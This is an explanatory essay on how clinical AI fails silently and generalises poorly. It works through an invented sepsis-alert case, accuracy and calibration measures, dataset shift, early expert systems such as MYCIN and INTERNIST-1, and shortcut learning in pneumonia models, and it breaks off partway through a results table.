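# Silent failure and brittle generalisation of AI in clinical care

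## Clinical AI, how it is tested, and what makes a failure silent

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses information about a patient to make a judgement a clinician would otherwise make, such as how likely the patient is to deteriorate, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a symptom can wait until morning. Most current systems are statistical models that developers fit to large numbers of past cases and then apply to new patients. This method has two weaknesses that directly affect safety. A *silent failure* is a wrong output that raises no error, looks normal and goes unnoticed when someone uses it. *Brittle generalisation* is good performance on cases like those in the tests, but much worse performance on cases that differ in clinically important ways. The two often occur together, because the system still produces a number or a sentence in the usual format for a patient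 unlike any in the earlier data.

Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of system. Risk scores use values from the electronic patient record, such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the chance of an event. Image readers report findings from X-rays, scans or photographs of the skin. Language models take text and return text, such as a summary or second opinion for a clinician, or advice for a patient on what to do. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey in which 81% of US hospitals reported using AI, with 70% using it to predict risks for inpatients, 55% to help interpret images and 32% for patient-facing chatbots.

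### One patient and one alert

Mrs Dunne and her numbers are invented. Her hospital runs an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The alert works roughly like the one from the records company Epic Systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Epic's alert recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

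A 71-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department at 14:00, vomiting and slightly confused. At breakfast she had shaking chills and took paracetamol, so her temperature is now 37.4 °C. The nurse records the chills only in a free-text note, but the model takes its inputs only from structured fields. Because structured datasets rarely hold symptoms, Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026) had professional abstractors collect them by hand from clinicians' notes for *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*.

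At 15:00 the laboratory has not yet reported her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing. Her latest blood pressure reading, which is low, is on a slip of paper and has not been entered. The software fills both gaps with typical values and returns a score of 22, with no sign that any data were missing.

The hospital has set its alert threshold at 25. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms, and each hospital chooses its own trade-off. A score of 22 triggers no alert, so the screen looks the same as it would for a patient with a sprained wrist.

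At 15:30 someone enters the blood pressure, the score rises to 27 and the alert fires. The doctor on duty has already seen six false alerts that day, attributes the low pressure to dehydration and dismisses the alert, which mutes further alerts for eight hours. At 17:00 the lactate comes back high and the score jumps to 48, but alerts are still muted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, warn of this sequence, in which dismissing an early alert that looks false suppresses a later one that matters.

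At 20:30 Mrs Dunne's blood pressure collapses. An intensive-care doctor recognises septic shock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Some days later an analyst checks her record against the Sepsis-3 consensus criteria. The version that Wong and colleagues use requires a culture and a course of antibiotics close together in time, plus a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. Mrs Dunne meets these criteria. This confirmed answer is the *label* for her case, and people will later judge the model's output against it.

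Errors can go unnoticed even here, because the criteria depend partly on what clinicians ordered. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspects may have no culture or antibiotics on record. The analyst then classifies that patient as not having sepsis and counts the missing alert as correct. Mrs Dunne's case shows the opposite flaw. One common way of testing a model is to take the highest score in the hours before sepsis began and check whether it passed the threshold. Hers passed it five hours early, so her case counts as a success.

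### Visible and silent failures

If the server had crashed at 15:00, staff would have seen an empty field and relied on their own examination. If the score had been 640, somebody would have called the IT department. Either failure would have prompted a check, but the score of 22 did not, because it is a reasonable score for a woman with a stomach upset.

For image classifiers, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses a narrower definition. Many of these systems attach a confidence score to each finding so that a hospital can send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Under this definition, a silent failure is a wrong finding with high confidence, which this safeguard does not catch. Language models can also fail silently. According to the 2026 review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, reviewers under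 time pressure may accept text that is fluent but wrong, and omissions are harder to spot than visible errors. For example, a wrong dose in a discharge summary is at least there for the reader to question, whereas a missing allergy is not.

Whether a failure stays silent therefore depends on the user as well as the software. The nurse at 15:00 had no reason to question the figure of 22, but a doctor with the lactate result would have found it odd.

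### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the hospital runs its alert on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The alert fires for 30 of those 50 and misses the other 20, so its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, is 60%. It stays off for 855 of the 950 patients without sepsis, so its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%. It fires for the other 95, so only 30 of the 125 alerts are right, about one in four. The share of alerts that are right, the *positive predictive value*, falls as the condition gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

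Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold and measures only ranking. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. If two patients with sepsis score 70 and 30, and four without it score 10, 20, 40 and 50, there are eight ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in six of those pairs, four with the score of 70 and two with the score of 30, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

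A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the condition. Calibration applies only to outputs meant as probabilities, which a score from 0 to 100 may not be. Statisticians often summarise it by a slope, which is 1 when the predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, but predictions with a slope of 1 can still be wrong. If a model halves every patient's odds, the order of patients does not change, so the AUROC stays the same, and the slope remains 1. Yet a patient whose true risk is 30% now shows a risk of about 18%, and a hospital that acts at 20% would not respond. Models already in hospital use can lose calibration in this way while still ranking patients well.

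Bungert and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model can still fail silently. If a model assigns a 2% risk of sepsis to each of 100 patients and two of them develop it, the model is perfectly calibrated but has missed both cases.

All of these measures require labels, which become available only after a *label delay*, the time between a model's output and its label becoming known. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives typical delays for four systems at one Russian healthcare organisation: one to three days for transfer to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis, one to four weeks for outcomes after a scan, and two to eight weeks for a specialist diagnosis. If a sepsis model scores 200 patients a day and the label delay is 14 days, it will have scored 2,800 patients before the first day's labels are complete.

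### Validation and dataset shift

*Validation* means testing a model on data outside its training set. Kopanitsa distinguishes three forms. Suppose a team trains a model on data from 8,000 patients treated at one hospital between 2018 and 2021. Testing it on another 2,000 patients from the same hospital and years is internal validation. Testing it on 2,000 patients from the same hospital in 2022 is temporal validation, and testing it on 2,000 from a hospital in another city is external validation. A good result is more informative the more the test data differ from the training data, but each test provides evidence only about patients and working practices like those it includes. A model that reads skin images might find 90 of 100 cancers of the types in its training data but only 45 of 100 of a type that was absent. This drop in performance is an example of brittle generalisation, and a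 test set that also lacks the absent type cannot reveal it.

*Dataset shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One of its two forms is *input shift*, in which the mix of patients changes but a patient with given features carries the same risk as before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly people and then used on younger ones. If 60% of the training patients were over 65 and only 20% of the clinic's are, the model may still do well if it had enough young patients to learn from, but if it had only five, its outputs for young patients are little better than guesses.

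In a *concept shift*, the relationship between the features and the outcome changes. Suppose doctors at a hospital order a lactate test only when they are worried, and 30 of every 100 patients with such an order turn out to have sepsis, so the order is a useful warning sign. When management makes the test routine for all admissions, the figure drops to 5 in 100. A model that gives weight to the order now overestimates the risk of sepsis, although its code has not changed.

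Guan and colleagues list a change in how common the disease is as a separate type. It affects both the inputs and what they imply. Suppose 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients show a certain pattern of vital signs. In a hospital where one patient in ten has sepsis, the chance of sepsis given the pattern is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. In a hospital where one in five has it, the chance is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. A model from the first hospital would underestimate the risk in the second.

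The causes are more physical for images. Bungert and colleagues distinguish corruption of the image (blur, noise, poor exposure), a change of scanner or protocol, and a form of the disease that the training images lacked. Guan and colleagues write that performance usually declines slowly after a shift, but a single anomalous input can cause sudden failure, as when an extreme laboratory value yields a confident wrong answer.

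### Error, harm and urgency

A wrong output does not always harm the patient. If Mrs Dunne's doctor had suspected sepsis on sight and given antibiotics at 14:30, the score of 22 would still have been wrong, but it would not have hurt her. A correct output can also fail to help. The 2026 scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* describes systems that are clinically ineffective because the output arrives too late, because responsibility for it is unclear or because no feasible action follows. False alarms also cause harm by leading to needless treatment and using up attention. Studies of clinical AI mostly count errors because errors are easier to observe than harm; Kopanitsa, for instance, deliberately left out patient outcomes. Working out the harm from an error rate requires knowing what people did with the output and how much the lost time mattered.

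Calling a case *urgent* means judging that delay would be harmful. That judgement combines the chance that the patient has a dangerous condition with the harm that each further hour of delay would do if they had it.

If a healthy man of 30 has a temperature of 38.4 °C and no other complaint, the lack of other symptoms is reassuring. He probably has a virus, and if he is among the few with something worse, he will most likely develop further symptoms in time to seek help. The same lack of symptoms tells a doctor very little about a woman of 30 with the same temperature who had chemotherapy ten days ago. The drugs have depleted her neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, so an infection can overwhelm her within hours. Because neutrophils also produce much of the pus and inflammation that doctors look for, fever may be the only early sign.

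Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a serious bacterial infection is 1 in 200 for him and 1 in 5 for her. Suppose also that, if the infection is present, a six-hour delay adds one percentage point to his risk of death and five to hers. Waiting then adds 1 in 20,000 to his overall risk of death and 1 in 100 to hers, which is 200 times as much for the same temperature.

Sepsis guidelines follow the same logic. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) advises antibiotics ideally within one hour if shock may be present or sepsis is probable. For patients without shock, it suggests a rapid investigation if sepsis is possible, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely in these patients, it suggests withholding antibiotics and watching the patient. It also warns against ruling sepsis in or out on any single test. The ordering of these cases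 is better supported than the exact time limits. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for each limit as very low, no doubt partly because, as Conlon and colleagues note, trials that randomise antibiotic timing are hard to run and most of the data are observational.

Mrs Dunne had possible sepsis without shock at 15:30 and got her antibiotics after 20:30, well outside the three hours. The delay worsened her odds, though nobody can say whether she in particular would have done better with earlier treatment. Her doctor judged her case less urgent than it was, which is called *under-triage*. Sending the healthy man with a fever to the front of the queue would be *over-triage*. He would have an unnecessary work-up, and the people behind him would wait longer. A system whose inputs include temperature and pulse but not the cancer clinic's drug records cannot distinguish between these two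 patients, so it will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

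## 1970s to 1990s: why clinical variation could not be written out as rules

Some early diagnostic programs used statistics to distinguish between causes of a single complaint, such as abdominal pain. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, developed in the 1970s, relied on expert knowledge instead. Researchers asked specialists how they reasoned, encoded their answers, and corrected the program by hand when it got a test case wrong. Such a program could use only the facts, and reach only the conclusions, that somebody had written into it.

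MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with bacteria in the blood. It stored its knowledge as production rules, which are if-then statements. Under a typical rule, an organism that is rod-shaped, does not hold the purple dye of the Gram stain and grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides*. The program started from a question, such as which organism was present, looked for rules that could answer it, and prompted the doctor for any facts those rules required. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) reported that MYCIN was beginning to perform at a high level on this task.

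*Knowledge Engineering*, by members of the Stanford group, describes putting specialist knowledge into a program as a bottleneck. Separate rules eased this problem because a specialist could add a piece of knowledge without rewriting the program. The first version of DENDRAL, the group's earlier chemistry program, held facts such as the atomic weight of carbon in its code, so someone had to change the code whenever a new element came up.

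A rule applies whenever its conditions hold, so its author has to write conditions that exclude every case in which the conclusion would be wrong. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes MYCIN as a well-known example of a program that concentrates on one task and often contains no statement of where its knowledge stops. If all the rules concern bacteria, none of them covers a fever caused by a drug reaction, and the output may not show the doctor that the rules don't cover this patient. Computer scientists call such programs brittle. The weakness resembles brittle generalisation in a learned model, except that the gap is in what the experts wrote down rather than in the training data.

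### INTERNIST-1 and its test

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Its medical knowledge came largely from one clinician, Jack Myers, who worked with the computer scientist Harry Pople. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalled that people nicknamed the project "Jack in the box" and that Pople designed his first programs to copy Myers's way of diagnosing.

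Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base that had taken 15 person-years to build. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases, using a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. Each finding in a profile had an *evoking strength* (how strongly it suggests the disease) and a *frequency* (how often patients with the disease have it). Each finding also had an *import*, the same for every disease, for how badly it needs an explanation. The team set these numbers by judgement, because the medical literature rarely gave real ones. The program then turned them into points for or against each disease:

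| Value | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A patient might have jaundice, long-term alcoholism and the small spider-shaped blood vessels that liver disease produces on the skin. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, these findings have evoking strengths of 1, 2 and 2, which together give 24 points. Fever has a frequency of 4, so its absence subtracts 15. One finding of import 3 that the disease does not explain would subtract another 10, bringing the total to −1. Because the score is a plain sum, the absence of fever subtracts 15 points for every patient, even one who, like Mrs Dunne, took paracetamol at breakfast, which can hide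 a fever.

The program next grouped the diseases that competed to explain the same findings. It accepted the leading diagnosis if it had no competitor or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, and otherwise asked more questions. If it ran out of useful questions, it listed the candidates and left the diagnosis open. This was an early form of *abstention*, in which a system gives no output for a case it classes as too uncertain or too unlike its training data. INTERNIST-1 abstained only when two or more candidates remained too close to separate, so if the true disease was missing from its knowledge base, it could accept a wrong one that had no close competitor.

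No part of the score measured danger. Import came closest, but it rated how much a finding needed explaining, not how soon the patient might die. In a sample consultation published by Miller and colleagues, an older woman has jaundice, an enlarged liver, sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain on breathing. The program temporarily set the chest symptoms aside because they did not fit its leading diagnosis, a chronic hepatitis. It then tried to distinguish that from another slow liver disease, and its next question was about fats in the blood. In an emergency department the chest symptoms would come first, because they can mean a clot in the lung. The case was an exercise with no patient waiting, and the program could return to the chest symptoms after settling the liver diagnosis, but the order of its work depended only on the points.

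The program also could not represent time. Users entered all findings as a single list, whatever order they had appeared in. A few terms had timing built in, such as breathlessness of abrupt onset, but the list did not show whether a symptom was getting worse.

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 of 42 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, choosing those whose major diagnoses were all in its knowledge base. The program got 25 of the 43 major diagnoses right, counting tentative diagnoses that it ranked first. The hospital's clinicians got 28 right, and the experts who discussed the cases in print got 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, compared with 13 for each group of doctors.

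This was a remarkable result for a hand-built point system, but it is little evidence of how the program would handle cases like the 23 left out. The team considered those cases an unfair test because the program could not reach a diagnosis it did not contain. A hospital cannot select its patients in this way. The team estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, a patient with three such diagnoses has a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of having all three covered. Miller and colleagues said that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use and that the test was not meant to validate it for that purpose.

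INTERNIST-1 attributed a finding to the wrong cause in six instances. One patient had low blood potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help to bring on encephalopathy, so a doctor would have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. INTERNIST-1 treated the encephalopathy as the cause and did not search for another. In two failures the program did not recognise severity. One of these also involved low potassium, which can upset the heart's rhythm if it is low enough.

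By the 1990s companies were selling diagnostic programs. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (the successor to INTERNIST-1) on 105 difficult cases that ten experts had written up from real patients. No program did best on every measure. Coverage was still a problem, and when Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) compared the scores in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*, they included whether each program's knowledge base contained the diagnosis for each case. It is much harder to add every way a disease can appear alongside others than to add a missing disease.

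### Counting the combinations

Each yes-or-no fact about a patient, such as whether she has diabetes, takes a blood thinner or has had recent surgery, doubles the number of possible combinations. Forty such facts give 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A committee that dealt with one combination every second would need about 35,000 years to cover them all.

Most of those combinations will never occur, and few medical decisions depend on 40 facts at once, so it is fairer to count only three facts at a time. There are 9,880 ways to choose three facts out of 40, and each set has eight yes-or-no patterns, which makes 79,040 combinations. A large team might just manage to write a rule for each, but it would struggle to find patients to check the rules against.

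Suppose that each factor is present in 5% of patients, independently of the others. Any given three factors then occur together in 0.05³ of patients, or one in 8,000, so a set of 10,000 cases will contain 1.25 such cases on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.000125)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 29%, so about 2,800 of the 9,880 possible triples would be absent. A given set of four factors would be absent about 94% of the time.

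One example is also too few to learn from, since it shows only whether one patient did badly. A team would need 400,000 patients to expect 50 examples of a given triple. Test sets are usually smaller than training sets, so they run out of examples sooner, a problem that became prominent in studies from 2019 to 2022.

Real factors are not independent. Diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease often occur together, so this triple is much more common than the calculation implies, while others are rarer. *Reducing complexity* reports that 99% of the 15,180 possible triples from a list of 46 chronic conditions occurred in a large set of insurance claims. This is encouraging for triples, but the difficulty returns with four, five or six conditions, which many older patients have.

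### Combinations in real patients

The largest counts come from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people in the United States. *Understanding the High Prevalence of Low-Prevalence Chronic Disease Combinations* (Rezaee, LeRoy and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2011 analysis of about 32 million members by Sorace and colleagues. About a third of members had none of the chronic conditions in the analysis. Another third had one of the 100 most common combinations. The remaining third were spread over more than two million other combinations and accounted for 79% of spending.

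Rezaee and colleagues put the average at 10 or 11 people per combination nationwide. Excluding the 100 most common combinations, the average is closer to five, so a single hospital would usually see one of those people or none. Accounting for age, sex and genetic differences would divide the groups further. But the counts come from billing codes, which contain mistakes and reflect what insurers pay for, so some of the rare combinations are probably artefacts of billing.

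MaCurdy and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Challenges in Controlling Medicare Spending*, counted the combinations of 44 broad illness categories that occurred among 32.9 million patients in 2009. Their unit was the patient-month, one patient's set of illnesses in one month, so the same person can appear several times. The number of possible combinations and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

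| Illnesses at once | Possible combinations | Combinations that occurred | Share that occurred | Patient-months per combination that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 946 | 932 | 99% | 52,000 |
| 3 | 13,244 | 10,784 | 81% | 2,300 |
| 4 | 135,751 | 60,332 | 44% | 210 |
| 5 | 1,086,008 | 175,975 | 16% | 41 |
| 6 | 7,059,052 | 305,757 | 4% | 14 |

A national data set covers pairs of illnesses well, but even it has only 14 patient-months for the average combination of six illnesses, and these may come from just a handful of people. With a finer classification of 71 conditions, the patients in the bottom row had more than a million combinations, and the average fell to about four patient-months.

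Treatment varies too. *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network* (Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) examined the order in which patients received drugs for high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or depression. According to Stanford Bio-X, an institute at one of the participating universities, the data covered 250 million patients at 11 sites in four countries. Almost 25% of the patients with high blood pressure received a sequence of drugs that nobody else in the cohort did. For diabetes and depression the figure was about 10%.

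Drug sequences are weaker evidence about disease than the Medicare counts, because they reflect doctors' habits, prices and side effects as well as the patient's body. The first step in treating diabetes was much more uniform because most doctors began with metformin. But many clinical models also use drug history as an input, and these patients' full drug histories had no precedent.

### Learning without an example of every combination

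A statistical model can, however, estimate the risk for a combination of factors missing from its data if it can estimate each factor's effect separately and then combine them. Suppose a patient with no risk factors has odds of 1 to 99 of some complication, and each of three factors doubles the odds. A patient with all three has odds of 8 to 99, a risk of about 7.5%. In the set of 10,000 cases, each factor is present in about 500 patients, which is enough for a fair estimate of its effect. If the effects do combine in this way, 7.5% is correct even if no patient in the data had all three factors.

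Such a model of 40 factors has 41 numbers to estimate, one for each factor and one for the starting risk. Allowing every pair of factors to have its own extra effect brings the total to 821, and adding every triple brings it to 10,701, which is more than the number of cases. The reply therefore holds only if most factors act separately, or at least if the exceptions involve few factors at a time. According to *Reducing complexity*, researchers who study patients with several diseases often assume that the individual diseases account for most of the effect and that interactions may add to it.

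Illnesses may get in the way of each other's treatment. For example, ACE inhibitors, a usual treatment for heart failure, may be unsuitable for a patient who takes certain painkillers for another condition. MaCurdy and Bhattacharya's cost figures partly support this. A patient with one illness cost Medicare $424 a month on average. If costs simply added up, a patient with five would cost about $2,120, but the actual figure was $3,909.

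This is evidence against simple addition, but weaker evidence than it first appears. The extra cost follows a smooth curve, which MaCurdy and Bhattacharya reproduce fairly well with a formula that uses only the number of illnesses and two dollar amounts. A model can learn a regular pattern like this from common cases and apply it to rare ones. An effect peculiar to one combination of illnesses is harder to learn. These findings also concern cost rather than diagnosis, and a pattern that holds for average bills may not hold for a patient's immediate risk of death.

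INTERNIST-1 gave separate points for a bile pigment in the blood and the same pigment in the urine. The first usually causes the second, so the program counted one abnormality twice and favoured common diagnoses. Miller and colleagues proposed placing a layer of bodily states, such as disturbed handling of that pigment, between the findings and the diseases. This was another way to reduce the number of combinations a program had to cover, because many combinations of findings lead to the same few states. A learned model may form a similar layer by itself if its data reflect the underlying physiology.

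The reply works best when the important factors are in the record, each is reasonably common, and their effects either combine in a regular way or depart from that pattern in pairs of factors that often appear together in the data. Much of routine medicine is probably like this. The expected ten-year risk of stroke, for instance, is a sum of many modest influences, and a small error in one of them rarely changes what a doctor should do today.

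### Where urgent cases break the pattern

In an emergency, one fact about a patient can reverse the meaning of another. Doctors measure carbon dioxide in the blood to see how well a patient is breathing, and for most patients a normal level is reassuring. But someone in a severe asthma attack breathes fast, which should push the level below normal, so a normal reading can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon need a ventilator.

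In this invented example, the risk of needing that machine among patients without asthma is 4% if carbon dioxide is low and 1% if it is normal. Among patients in a severe asthma attack, it is 5% if carbon dioxide is low and 20% if it is normal. A model that assumes asthma and carbon dioxide affect risk separately has data on the first three groups but not the fourth. In patients without asthma, a normal level cuts the odds to about a quarter, so the model applies the same cut to a patient in a severe attack. It returns a risk of 1.3%, about a fifteenth of the true one. That figure looks too ordinary to alarm anyone, so the patient can be left in a side room during the hour that matters most.

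A model that allows pairs of factors to interact could get this right, but only with enough examples. If one patient in 200 has a severe attack and a tenth of those have a normal reading, 10,000 cases contain five such patients. At a risk of 20%, about one of them will need the machine. One event is hardly enough evidence to override a rule that works for thousands of other patients, and ignoring the exception barely increases the model's average error.

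The rule-writers had an advantage here because a chest physician can state the asthma exception in one sentence without any data, and a program like MYCIN could store it. But somebody has to think of each exception before the patient arrives, and every exception may have its own exceptions. Language models learn from medical texts that state many such exceptions, and studies from 2023 to 2026 tested whether this lets them judge urgency correctly in unfamiliar cases.

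Neither rule-based nor learned systems can use a fact that is missing from the record. Miller and colleagues found that INTERNIST-1's vocabulary of 3,550 terms sometimes had no term for an important finding. Hospital databases have the same limitation, as with Mrs Dunne's chills, and they also lack anything that nobody asked about.

A database might hold 1,000 patients whose records look identical. Suppose 20 of them recently took a drug that suppresses the immune system, but the database doesn't record it. Their risk of a fatal infection is 20%, while the risk for the other 980 is 0.5%. The best possible model would give all 1,000 the average risk, about 0.9%. That figure is perfectly calibrated for the group but more than 20 times too low for the 20 patients in danger. A million more records with the same columns would make the 0.9% more precise but would not help the model identify those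 patients.

Sometimes the record contains indirect evidence of the missing fact, such as a worried doctor's order for a lactate test. Nobody writing rules by hand would have listed the order itself as a sign of disease, but a model that learns from records can use it as one without its developers noticing.

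## 2015 to 2021: learned models that relied on misleading cues

Researchers hoped that, with enough data, learned models would capture the variation that nobody could write out as rules. In the mid-1990s, a project at several American institutions compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. On one of its data sets, a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of adjustable calculations, reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weighted effect per factor. The researchers still decided that the network was too dangerous to use on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) set out their reasons two decades later.

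### How training rewards a misleading cue

To train a model, developers run it on cases with known labels, measure its average error and adjust its internal numbers to reduce it. Any feature that happens to go with the label can help lower this error, whether or not it is a sign of disease.

Suppose a training set holds 500 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 1% of the second's. A model that predicts the overall rate of 15.5% for every image has a mean squared error of 0.131. This is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. If the model can tell the hospitals apart by a printed marker and predicts 30% or 1% accordingly, the error falls to 0.110. Training will favour the marker because it reduces the error, even though the model uses no information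 about the lungs.

The marker is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this problem. They count any decision rule as a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. A test set drawn at random from the same two hospitals contains the same markers, so a model that relies on the shortcut will still score well. Models that use quite different cues can also score equally well on that test set, which is called underspecification.

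### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

The pneumonia project was meant to decide which patients to admit. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) says that low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and instructions to call if they felt no better, while high-risk patients would go into hospital. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data set, which held 14,199 patients with 46 features each, 10.86% of whom had died.

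One of the methods in the original project produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than average. Caruana noted in 2017 that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

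The held-out test could not expose the problem. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352 from the same data. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care and died less often, so a low predicted risk counted as correct. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning to predict low risk for these patients improves a model's score on the test set. The same would probably have been true of a test at another hospital if its doctors also treated asthmatic patients aggressively.

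Suppose, using invented figures, that pneumonia kills 5 in 100 patients with asthma who go straight to intensive care and 20 in 100 who go home with tablets. The model predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma because nearly all of those in its data had intensive care. If the hospital admits only patients with a predicted risk above 8%, it sends the next patient with asthma home, where her risk is 20%. The model ranks a patient who needs a bed within the hour below people who could safely wait, and this under-triage would also be a silent failure.

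The figure of 5% was accurate for the patients in the data, but it becomes wrong when someone uses it to withhold the care that produced it. A conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, states that patients with asthma are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. In his 2022 talk, Caruana said the unrepaired model was good for health insurers, who want to forecast deaths under the usual care, but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatment.

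The problem came to light because someone could read the rule. The neural network had no rules to read, and the researchers assumed that it had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not find out what else needed correcting. For instance, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment.

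Caruana and colleagues then tried a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect or redraw each curve. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. Nobody had recognised those two patterns in the 1990s, even though the project already had readable models. A readable model therefore helps only if someone with medical knowledge examines it closely.

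Repairing the model also takes judgement. Setting the effect of asthma to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference to risk, which is also wrong if it puts untreated patients in more danger. The data are not enough to estimate a value above zero, because few patients with asthma went untreated and withholding care to find out would be unethical. Deleting the asthma column may not be enough, since related features such as wheezing can carry part of the same pattern.

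### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

The pneumonia data had 46 named features, whereas an X-ray has only pixels, from which a convolutional neural network, then the usual type for images, computes its own features. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had almost seven million adjustable numbers, far too many for a doctor to go through.

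Zech and colleagues assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

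The first test set mixed patients from the same two hospitals as the training set, which made the network look better than it was at either. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The pooled figure can exceed both because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in a pooled test many pairs span the two hospitals. The study's figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in that test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. In about 74% of pairs, then, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In nearly all the remaining pairs, both patients are from the same hospital, so ranking by hospital produces a tie, which counts as half right. The total is about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that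 Zech and colleagues got when they ranked patients by hospital alone.

The team next checked whether a second network could tell which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

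This showed that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, all with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
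|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
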